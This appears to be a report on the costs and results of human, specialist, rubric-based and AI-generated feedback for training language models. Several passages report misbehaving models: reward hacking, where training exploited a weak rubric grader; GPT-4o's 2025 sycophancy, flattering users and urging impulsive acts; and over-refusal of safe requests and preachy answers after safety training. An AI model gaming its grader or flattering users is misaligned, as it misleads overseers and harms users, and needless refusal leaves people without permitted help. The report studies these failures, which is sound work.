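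The vendors' raters also used the scale differently. Scale AI's raters, who did the first three parts, mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's raters more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier.

Specialist labels seem to have been worth a premium. A reward model trained only on the 4,918 science and mathematics comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, compared with 77.1% for one trained on the 18,638 general comparisons. On a second test, JudgeBench, it scored 68.9% against 69.7%. The specialist model did about as well with about a quarter as much data. The last 10,000 general comparisons probably added little, however, so this doesn't mean that each specialist label was worth four general ones.

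Expert raters did little to help a reward model identify correct code when their guidelines also covered other qualities. NVIDIA told its software engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons chose the correct program 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding questions, where guessing would give about 50%. These labels may suit everyday programming, but a lab that only wants working code can run tests for less than it would pay expert raters.

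The answers came from 17 existing models, so the data wasn't on-policy for Llama 3.3 70B, the model NVIDIA later trained. Training with a reward model built from the three English parts of the data still raised that model's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult user requests. Training with an earlier NVIDIA reward model raised it to 80.7.

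### Pay in 2026

Specialist pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Most lawyers earn much less than $400. The table shows the lowest and highest platform medians as of December 4, 2026, from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects pay from the platforms' public job boards.

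| Field | Lowest median | Highest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Part of each gap reflects differences in workers' countries and experience. The figures are the pay that platforms offer workers and exclude the vendor's share. For mathematics and science jobs open to people in the United States, the median across all platforms was $90 an hour, so $100 is a reasonable assumption for a specialist.

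If such a specialist needs 30 minutes per comparison, each usable comparison costs $112.50, with the same allowances as before for checking, markup and rejected work.

| Illustrative case | Cost each | Cost of 100,000 | Weeks for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at $30 an hour | $5.63 | $562,500 | 8.3 |
| 10 minutes at $30 (WebGPT's pace) | $11.25 | $1.1 million | 16.7 |
| 30 minutes at $30 | $33.75 | $3.4 million | 50 |
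| 30 minutes at $100 | $112.50 | $11.3 million | 50 |
| 30 minutes at $400 | $450 | $45 million | 50 |

The cost rises twentyfold from the first case to the fourth because the work takes six times as long and the rate of pay is a little over three times as high. A rich lab can absorb the higher pay more easily than the delay. By the end of the 50 weeks, the first comparisons would be almost a year old.

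Hiring more people is harder when they have other jobs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians contributed 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. The 100,000 specialist comparisons take 75,000 hours to label and check. At that rate, finishing in 50 weeks would take 750 clinicians, and finishing in eight weeks would take almost 4,700.

A lab can instead order fewer comparisons. The $562,500 that buys 100,000 ordinary comparisons buys 5,000 specialist ones. That is about as many as in the science and mathematics part of NVIDIA's dataset, but each would have one judgment, while NVIDIA collected at least three.

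### From comparisons to rubrics

Labs can also ask specialists to write rubrics, which stay useful longer than comparisons between two particular answers. A rubric lists what any good answer to a task must contain or avoid, so a model can use it to grade answers that didn't exist when the specialist wrote it. A reward model can score new answers too, but it has to extrapolate from old ones rather than apply stated requirements.

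The feature by 科技迷M traces the demand for rubrics to a worry that progress was about to level off. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception because code can be run to check whether it works. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write similarly strict tests for other kinds of work. Katya's first project at Mercor involved writing such tests, and each task took several hours before someone else reviewed it.

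Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a score by dividing the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight:

score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. An essential criterion is telling the user to call an ambulance, an important one is asking about other symptoms, an optional one is a calm tone, and the pitfall is suggesting that the user wait and see. A calm answer that recommends an ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76.

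Writing good criteria takes care. *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, requires each criterion to test one thing and to be clearly true or false of an answer. Experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. Agreement on comparisons is usually much lower, at 73%, but it is harder to agree on which of two answers is better than on whether a requirement is reasonable.

### When a rubric pays for itself

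If a specialist earning $100 an hour takes three hours to write a rubric, the same formula gives

3 × $100 × 1.2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.8 = $675

The rubric costs as much as 120 ordinary comparisons or six specialist ones. The specialist figure is the fairer measure because ordinary raters couldn't judge the answers reliably. If a lab would otherwise buy one specialist comparison on the task for every new version of its model, the rubric breaks even at the sixth version.

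The lab also has to pay to run the grading model. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers each time a task comes up in training, so five passes through the tasks would require 80 gradings per task. At an assumed 10 cents per grading, that adds $8 per task and moves the break-even point to the seventh version.

Actual rubrics take anywhere from minutes to hours:

- *FinProBench* (2026) puts a rubric for a financial task at about four hours, or 35 minutes when the writer can reuse criteria from the same occupation. At $100 an hour, the formula gives $900 and $131.
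- *LexRubric* (2026) paid legal experts $44.10 to $73.50 each per task for a reference answer and a rubric, which averaged 19 criteria. With several experts on each task, 872 tasks cost about $154,000, or $177 apiece.
- The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics* needed only 17.7 minutes for each accepted rubric, which cost $29.50 in pay. They were assessing AI-written medical documentation, a much narrower task than answering any medical question.

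The cheapest rubrics cost less than a single half-hour comparison, so they pay for themselves immediately. Their main limitation is that each covers only one task. A reward model trained on 100,000 specialist comparisons can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen. Those comparisons cost $11.25 million, which would instead buy three-hour rubrics for about 16,700 tasks, and the lab would have to hope that what its model learns on those tasks carries over to others.

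Large collections need many experts. HealthBench, which Gunjal and colleagues used to test their models, contains 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. If each rubric took three hours, writing them all would take 15,000 hours. Having a model draft the criteria helps, but *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, still needed about 150 hours of human work to correct the drafts.

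### How well rubrics work in training

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared human-written and AI-written rubrics. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations in several ways and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A grading model's overall rating | 23.9% |
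| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

In the three rubric cases, the grading model gave a single score based on the whole rubric instead of adding up weights. The one-point gap at the bottom could easily be due to chance. If a model can write an equally useful rubric from a reference answer, a lab could pay specialists only for the answer. Generating a rubric with OpenAI's o3 cost about two cents in the clinical study. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general virtues such as conciseness and correctness.

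However, the same inexpensive model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training answers and the final test. A model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, examined this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having three stronger models regrade the answers.

When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, training scores kept rising while the scores given by three stronger models levelled off. By the end of training on medical questions, all three rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit, up from 39% early on. Often the answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive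 to run, which is partly why labs use weak graders.

A better grader didn't fix every problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original's when they judged without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things to include, so longer answers with more claims had more chances to score points, and the rubrics didn't penalize false claims that the rubric writers hadn't anticipated.

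These rubrics came from a large automatically generated collection, and the judges were models too. Specialists might have written more criteria penalising errors and padding. But an expert who writes a rubric before training begins can't foresee every shortcut either, and training will reinforce any that the rubric misses.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a serious fault by meeting many minor criteria, and instead groups criteria that an answer must satisfy jointly. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable rubrics and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that graders gave high marks for empty assurances and generic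 safety advice, and revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

Rubrics save less money if specialists have to revise them during training. A half-hour revision by a specialist costs $112.50 by the formula, as much as a new comparison. A lab that had each rubric revised for every new version of its model would pay that amount each time, on top of the original $675, so it would always spend more than if it bought one comparison per version. Rubrics therefore save money only if they can be used for several versions without revision, or if models can revise them without an expert.

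## Replacing paid raters with AI judges or user ratings

A lab that changes its policy on medical questions has to replace many of its human labels, because raters made them under the old guidelines. If a model judges the answers instead, the lab can edit the written rule and run the judge again the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave this as a reason for replacing human safety labels with AI feedback (comparisons or scores that a model produces).

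### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wanted to change what an assistant aims for without collecting new labels each time. They wrote short principles about harmlessness, 16 for each of two training stages. The first stage teaches the model to rewrite its own bad answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
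2. The model criticizes its answer under a principle drawn at random, which might ask how the answer is unethical or illegal.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove those faults, then repeats the process with other principles, for four revisions in all.
4. Anthropic trains a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage replaces the rater. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate model reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. Anthropic uses the probability that this judge gives to each letter as the label. If p is the probability for answer a, the reward model's loss becomes

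loss = −p log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) − (1 − p) log σ( r(x, b) − r(x, a) )

With p = 1 this is the ordinary pairwise loss. With p = 0.7 the loss is lowest when a scores 0.85 points above b, so an uncertain judgment pushes the scores apart less. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Anthropic fixed this by keeping those probabilities between 40% and 60%.

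The judge produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At the 38 to 48 cents per comparison estimated earlier for Anthropic's raters, that many human labels would have cost $69,000 to $88,000 in wages. People had already supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and 42,496 of the provoking prompts, and they still made more than 18,000 further comparisons to evaluate the finished models.

In those evaluations, the new assistant was more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the two assistants had learned different policies, because Anthropic had collected the human labels under instructions that did not penalize evasion. It then told the evaluators to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive answer. The result shows that training with a new rule can work better than training on old labels, but not that a model judges better than people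 who follow the same rule.

Anthropic's assistants became preachy when trained for too long, adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though they judged this informally by reading samples. The method's main advantage is that the same correction with human labels would have required new guidelines and another round of collection.

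### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. OpenAI wanted tighter control. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe raters who ranked answers to people talking about self-harm and favoured those with the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting a habit like this usually means relabelling the data. OpenAI's alternative works as follows:

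1. Researchers write a policy on which requests the model should refuse and how. A request for criminal advice gets a brief apology and a refusal, while someone asking about methods of self-harm gets a refusal that acknowledges how they feel.
2. They break the policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user".
3. They rank combinations of these statements. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental one is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.
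4. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a new answer.
5. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model during reinforcement learning.

In symbols, the total reward for answer y to prompt x is

total(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is mostly the probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which a should rank above b, it then minimized

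max( 0, 1 + total(x, b) − total(x, a) )

The loss used to fit the rules' weights reaches zero only when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3 points and a good refusal 1, the rules must add at least 3 more points to the refusal than to the harmful answer. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. After a policy change, researchers can edit the affected statements, refit the weights and retrain the language model.

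The method's only human labels came from the researchers, who marked 518 answers to tune the grading model's instructions. For comparison, OpenAI asked experienced raters to collect and score four answers to each of the same prompts, which produced about 27,000 scores. Members of the research team then judged the resulting models without knowing which was which.

| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
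|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The model trained with rules clearly scores higher on it than the one trained with human labels, but its 1.3-point lead over the model without safety training could easily be due to chance. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users gives better evidence that the rules help. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's answers safe, compared with 85.7% without safety training and 98.8% with human labels.

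The human labels did badly partly because of which answers the dataset contained. It had too few low-scored examples of needless refusals, so the first model trained on the labels refused every safe request in the test. OpenAI repaired the data before making the comparison in the table, and better-planned collection might have narrowed the gap further. With rules, researchers can generate whatever kind of example is missing.

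OpenAI also tried the rules on a reward model trained with outdated safety labels, which had made the language model refuse too often. Adding the rules reduced these refusals by 10% and improved safety without any relabelling. This is the most direct evidence that a lab can use written rules instead of paying for new labels.

The approach needs a capable grader. OpenAI's largest grading model, similar in size to GPT-4, classified 93.6% of the statements correctly on the 518 answers, but the next largest scored only 74.8%. The 93.6% figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on those same answers. The policy must also break down into statements that are clearly true or false. Refusals and tasks with good rubrics suit this well, but there is no checklist for judging which of two poems is more moving.

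### What an AI label costs

Google researchers tested whether AI labels could replace human ones for summaries and general conversation as well as safety. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also made a widely useful estimate of the price, based on rates from September 2023. Judging two summaries of a Reddit post took 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. The judge did this twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4, one label cost

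2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

or about 6 cents. For the human price, the researchers used Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and summaries averaged 304 words, so a label cost 304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67. Reading that much takes about 75 seconds, so the price works out to $33 an hour, including the service's own share.

Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate leaves out training raters, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up AI labelling. It also doesn't allow for checking or rejected labels. The labels in Google's experiments came from its own PaLM 2 model, so the 6 cents is the price of a different model.

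The experiments are fairly strong evidence, because people judged the results. They preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels over the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. When they compared the two trained models directly, they split evenly. Results were similar for helpful conversation. For harmlessness, people rated 88% of the AI-labelled model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-labelled one.

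The judge matched the human choice on 78% of summary comparisons, but Google measured this only on comparisons where the rater had been very confident, which are easier than average. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's raters and researchers. Smaller judges were much less accurate. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of cases it chose whichever summary was in the same position after the two were swapped.

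AI judges also shorten turnaround time. A lab can use one without a reward model, in a variant that Google calls direct RLAIF. The judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the model trains, and the final score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. This avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date. People preferred summaries from a model trained this way 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels. However, the lab has to pay to run the judge on every answer the model writes during training.

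### The same money for each kind of data

Google's comparison used similar numbers of labels for both methods, but a lab can buy more labels when they are cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore held the budget fixed in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs about one or two cents, depending on the task.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
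|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played a user with a randomly chosen personality, then wrote two answers to that user. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the answers 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote set the label. Judging the conversations cost $1,053, compared with $16 for writing them. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so a lab willing to accept slightly noisier labels could have paid about 0.05 cents per pair by using one vote.

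Prices had fallen sharply since Google's estimate. The two readings that cost 5.7 cents with GPT-4 in 2023 would cost about 0.06 cents at Qwen-3-32B's rates, roughly a hundredth as much.

The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts for each task.

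Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the study tested both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, for example, fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 budget. Human data helped little at these budgets, and small amounts could make results worse. Qwen's win rate on summaries dropped from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human examples, and took about 6,000 examples to recover.

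At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries, where Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone, and Llama's summaries were worse than with either source alone.

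For the two models where human data did better, it did so with 10,000 examples against up to 98,000 synthetic ones. Each human example was probably more useful than a synthetic one, but not 130 times as useful, though it cost 130 times as much.

### How far the result can be trusted

An AI judge scored the final answers, and a model trained on another AI judge's choices may have learned biases the two judges share. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by judging 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, the AI judge agreed with two of them 72% and 76% of the time, and those two agreed with each other 80% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, these figures have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

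The judge also had instructions to prefer a shorter, well-formatted summary even if it covered somewhat less, which favoured the synthetic summaries. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for those trained on human data. The judge was therefore partly rewarding clean, short output. A model that has never been trained as an assistant can learn to produce this from a few thousand examples but not from 76. A lab that starts with a competent assistant has less to gain from such training.

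The price for human data is even less certain. The researchers calculated it by dividing at least $60,000 in payments to workers on Anthropic's red-teaming project by about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. But each sample was a whole conversation with one rating at the end, not a comparison between two answers. The human data in the helpfulness test came from NVIDIA's long comparisons, each judged by at least three people. The researchers tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60, a narrow range given how much the documented projects differ.

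| Assumed price of a human comparison | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| $0.43, midpoint of the estimate for Anthropic's raters | $4,300 |
| $1.30, as in the study | $13,000 |
| $5.63, the earlier base example with one label | $56,300 |
| $16.88, the same with three labels | $168,800 |

The study also counted only raters' pay, not management. Adding the earlier allowances for checking, rejected work and a vendor's share raises $1.30 to $2.93, which would strengthen the case for synthetic data. But the synthetic price also omits the time researchers spent designing prompts and the filters that discarded about half of the generated text.

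None of these corrections makes human data worthwhile at small budgets. Even at 43 cents each, $1,000 buys only about 2,300 human examples, and Qwen's summaries were still worse after training on 3,000 than before training. The crossover point is much less certain and could be anywhere from a few thousand dollars to well over $100,000. The study can't show what happens at budgets of millions of dollars, or when the model writing the answers is stronger than the 8-billion-parameter one it used. A stronger model might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

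### Under 20 raters and 26 million pairs

Banerjee and colleagues mixed human and synthetic examples in one pile. The Chinese company Skywork AI combined them differently for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, using a small set of human labels to direct and check a much larger number of AI judgments. It began with about 40 million comparisons from public datasets, most of them of unknown quality. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

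1. Fewer than 20 raters checked selected comparisons, and these became the trusted set.
2. The team trained a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models, then tested it on the trusted set.
3. For each trusted comparison, software looked for similar unchecked ones. It fetched eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and fewer if the model had been right and confident.
4. Several language models labelled the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in front of them as a guide.

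When the reward model made a correct prediction with probability p, the number of similar comparisons fetched for AI labelling was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A correct prediction made with 95% probability added one similar comparison, and one made with 60% probability added four. The AI labelling therefore went mostly to the kinds of comparison that were hard for the reward model to predict.

The second stage used no raters. Skywork trained another reward model on the trusted set alone, then used both reward models to sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Where an existing label looked wrong, it also used language models. It kept about 26 million pairs. At the raters' best pace of 3,000 a week, checking that many by hand would have taken 167 years.

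At the pace and prices given earlier, the raters produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels over the whole project, for between $8,000 and $82,000. (An appendix puts the number of human-verified pairs only at "fewer than 500K", which fits but is much less precise.)

In a one-round test, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score on several benchmarks by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above what it was without the examples. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement.

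How the raters worked mattered as much as whether there were any. A separate test gave them increasing amounts of help.

| What raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus a model's notes on how to judge the comparison | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, AI models and rules for using them | 74.2 |

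The raters labelled a different subset of the data in each condition, and the subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from raters working without help could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. Many data vendors forbid raters to use AI, but Skywork's results suggest that buyers may do better to allow it openly, as long as the rater remains responsible for the decision.

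Language models alone may now add more than 0.1 points. Skywork's early judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and the team could not afford to run the strongest judges of the time on everything. The small gain is also consistent with the success of synthetic data in the fixed-budget study, because that study started with models that had not been trained as assistants. Skywork started with a good reward model, which had much less to learn from ordinary AI labels.

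Skywork offers a sample budget of $50,000, with human labels at 50 cents, guided AI labels at 5 cents and automatic filtering at 1 cent per pair. Its suggested split spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 AI labels, which leaves nothing for the several million filtered pairs it also lists. Cutting the guided AI labels to 200,000 would free $15,000 for 1.5 million filtered pairs. At the raters' average pace, the human labels would still take 20 weeks and largely determine the schedule, despite being the smallest part of the dataset.

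### When users do the rating

User ratings cost even less than AI labels, and they come from people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them gave one thumbs-up or thumbs-down a week, OpenAI would receive five million ratings a week, 3.5 times the number of comparisons Meta bought for Llama 2 in 14 weeks.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, trained partly on user ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

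Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal. An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to flattery even if the primary signal has no fault. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the signals have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery in every conversation of that kind.

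OpenAI has not published its real weights. Meta was more cautious with its assistant, always giving users' heart reactions less weight than paid raters' judgments.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user felt on reading an answer. The user has no rating guidelines, usually sees no alternative answer, and may find out only weeks later that the advice was bad. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Another free source of preference data failed in a similar way in the fixed-budget study. Training on a dataset that treats the more popular of two Reddit comments as the better answer left all three models worse than before.

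*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes three kinds of test that failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automatic evaluations did not detect the sycophancy. Its human testers had instructions to look at tone and style, but none explicitly about sycophancy. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in a trial had liked it. That trial was not an independent check because it measured users' immediate approval, which the new training signal also rewarded.

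A targeted test would have been cheap, but it was hard to know that one was needed. If the old model gave in to a user's mistaken belief in 25% of test conversations and the new one did so in 35%, rating about 330 conversations for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the base example's $5.63 per conversation, rating all 660 would cost about $3,700.

OpenAI restored an earlier version and said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy, and add safeguards for honesty. The company still described user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2020 summarization paper, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the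 ways it can go wrong.

Treating thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently would be a sensible compromise. A lab can use a thumbs-down to choose conversations for paid raters, who can work out whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. The lab then uses the ratings to help decide how to spend its labelling budget, and never to reward the model directly.

### Where people are still needed

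People have to check the AI judges. If a judge agrees with careful raters about 75% of the time, measuring that rate to within three percentage points takes about 800 comparisons, 16 times as many as Banerjee and colleagues used for each task. Collecting three human labels for each comparison would cost about $13,500 at the earlier rates. That is much less than the $562,500 for a training set of 100,000 comparisons, but the lab has to repeat the check when it changes the judge or the judge's instructions, or when the trained model starts writing answers unlike those in the last check.

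Someone also has to decide the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that a lab has already set its policies after deliberation among the people concerned. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group should rework them. Human raters help with this almost by accident, because they disagree where a rule is unclear. The BeaverTails team rewrote its guidelines after such disagreements.

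An AI judge can hide the same ambiguity. In the fixed-budget study, the judge's repeated votes on summaries matched its own majority 88% of the time. Two of the study's authors, also using written instructions, agreed with each other on only 60% of the summary comparisons they made. The judge and the authors had different pairs and different instructions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a judge's consistency is weak evidence that its instructions are clear. A lab that uses an AI judge should occasionally give people the same instructions and read the cases where they disagree.

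Whether a judgment still needs a person depends on the subject. Skywork's team found that language models with search and code tools checked facts, mathematics and programs more efficiently than ordinary raters. When the team relabelled its trusted set, language models alone matched the original labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. This test may favour human judgment somewhat because people with AI tools made the original labels, but it is plausible that the models do fall further short on subjective comparisons.

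Lee and colleagues argue that trained experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, because an AI judge's biases could pass into the model and harm people. New subjects also need experts, because Skywork's judges worked best with similar human-labelled examples to follow, and a new subject has none. At the earlier specialist rate of $112.50 per comparison, a first set of 500 would cost about $56,000. A model could then label the rest, while specialists keep checking a sample of its choices.

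## What the cases share, and which feedback methods remain affordable

The table compares eight of the best-documented collection efforts. "Not disclosed" marks figures that the developers did not publish.

| Project | Raters | Comparisons | Agreement between raters | Labels per item | Turnaround | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 summaries (2019) | Not disclosed | Up to 60,000 per run | 46%, with four options | One, or five for a 5% sample | About 30 minutes | Gold questions |
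| OpenAI, Reddit summaries (2020) | About 36 | 64,832 | 72% | Mostly one | Batches of undisclosed length | Shared pool, researchers' own labels |
| OpenAI, WebGPT (2021) | 56 | 21,548 | 73% | More than one for some | Not disclosed | Tasks the researchers had also done |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | 73% | Mostly one | Not disclosed | Screening test, close contact |
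| Anthropic (2022) | About 30 regulars and a larger group | 162,000 | 63%, with researchers | One | About a week in the last stage | Spot checks of raters' writing |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Not disclosed | 1,418,091 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Weekly batches | Entrance tests, content managers |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 70 | 361,903 for each of two qualities | 62% and 61% | More than one for some | Not disclosed | Researchers inspected at least 10% |
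| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 (2025) | Over 6,400 | 40,476 | Kappa of 0.89 after filtering | Three to five | Not disclosed | Removal of outlying judgments |

Most of these projects bought one label per item and collected the labels in batches. Several also relied on a small core of raters, who did similar amounts of work. Their workloads ranged from nearly 1,300 rankings each for InstructGPT to about 2,150 comparisons each for WebGPT's top five, assuming those five supplied half of the total. NVIDIA gave each rater much less work and paid for several labels per item.

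The projects differed most in size and in how closely researchers worked with raters. They also differed in agreement, though we can compare the percentages only after converting them to kappa. If every option is equally likely by chance, 46% agreement with four options gives a kappa of 0.28. The BeaverTails comparisons give 0.25 and 0.22, and the three later OpenAI projects give about 0.45.

The BeaverTails raters therefore agreed slightly less than the raters in OpenAI's troubled 2019 project, yet their labelling method produced a much safer model in the Safe RLHF project. The 2019 labels did more damage because many raters apparently followed the same shortcut, rewarding copied sentences. Agreement rates can't reveal this kind of error and may even rise because of it.

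### What limits each method

A lab may be unable to use a feedback method because it can't pay for enough labels, the labels arrive too late, or the raters can't tell which answer is better. More money helps with buying labels, but it only partly helps with delays and sometimes doesn't help raters judge the answers at all.

Costs are easier to compare per hour. At the base rates given earlier, an hour of labelling costs a lab $67.50, including checking, rejected work and the vendor's share.

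Fully online RLHF is cheap by this measure. The 2,400 hours estimated for a run of 60,000 labels in 2019 would cost $162,000. But collecting those labels in 30 hours with eight-hour shifts would take about 240 people, each working only ten hours on average. A lab could hardly train them as thoroughly as OpenAI trained its later teams. The limit is time, and spending more would mostly add inexperienced raters.

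Batched RLHF removes the time pressure on labelling. Anthropic's online stage needed roughly 110 hours of labelling a week, which would cost about $7,400 at the base rates. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that a lab can use established methods to choose which of the new answers are most worth labelling. Money becomes the limit as the dataset grows, as with Llama 2, whose preference data cost an estimated $8 million.

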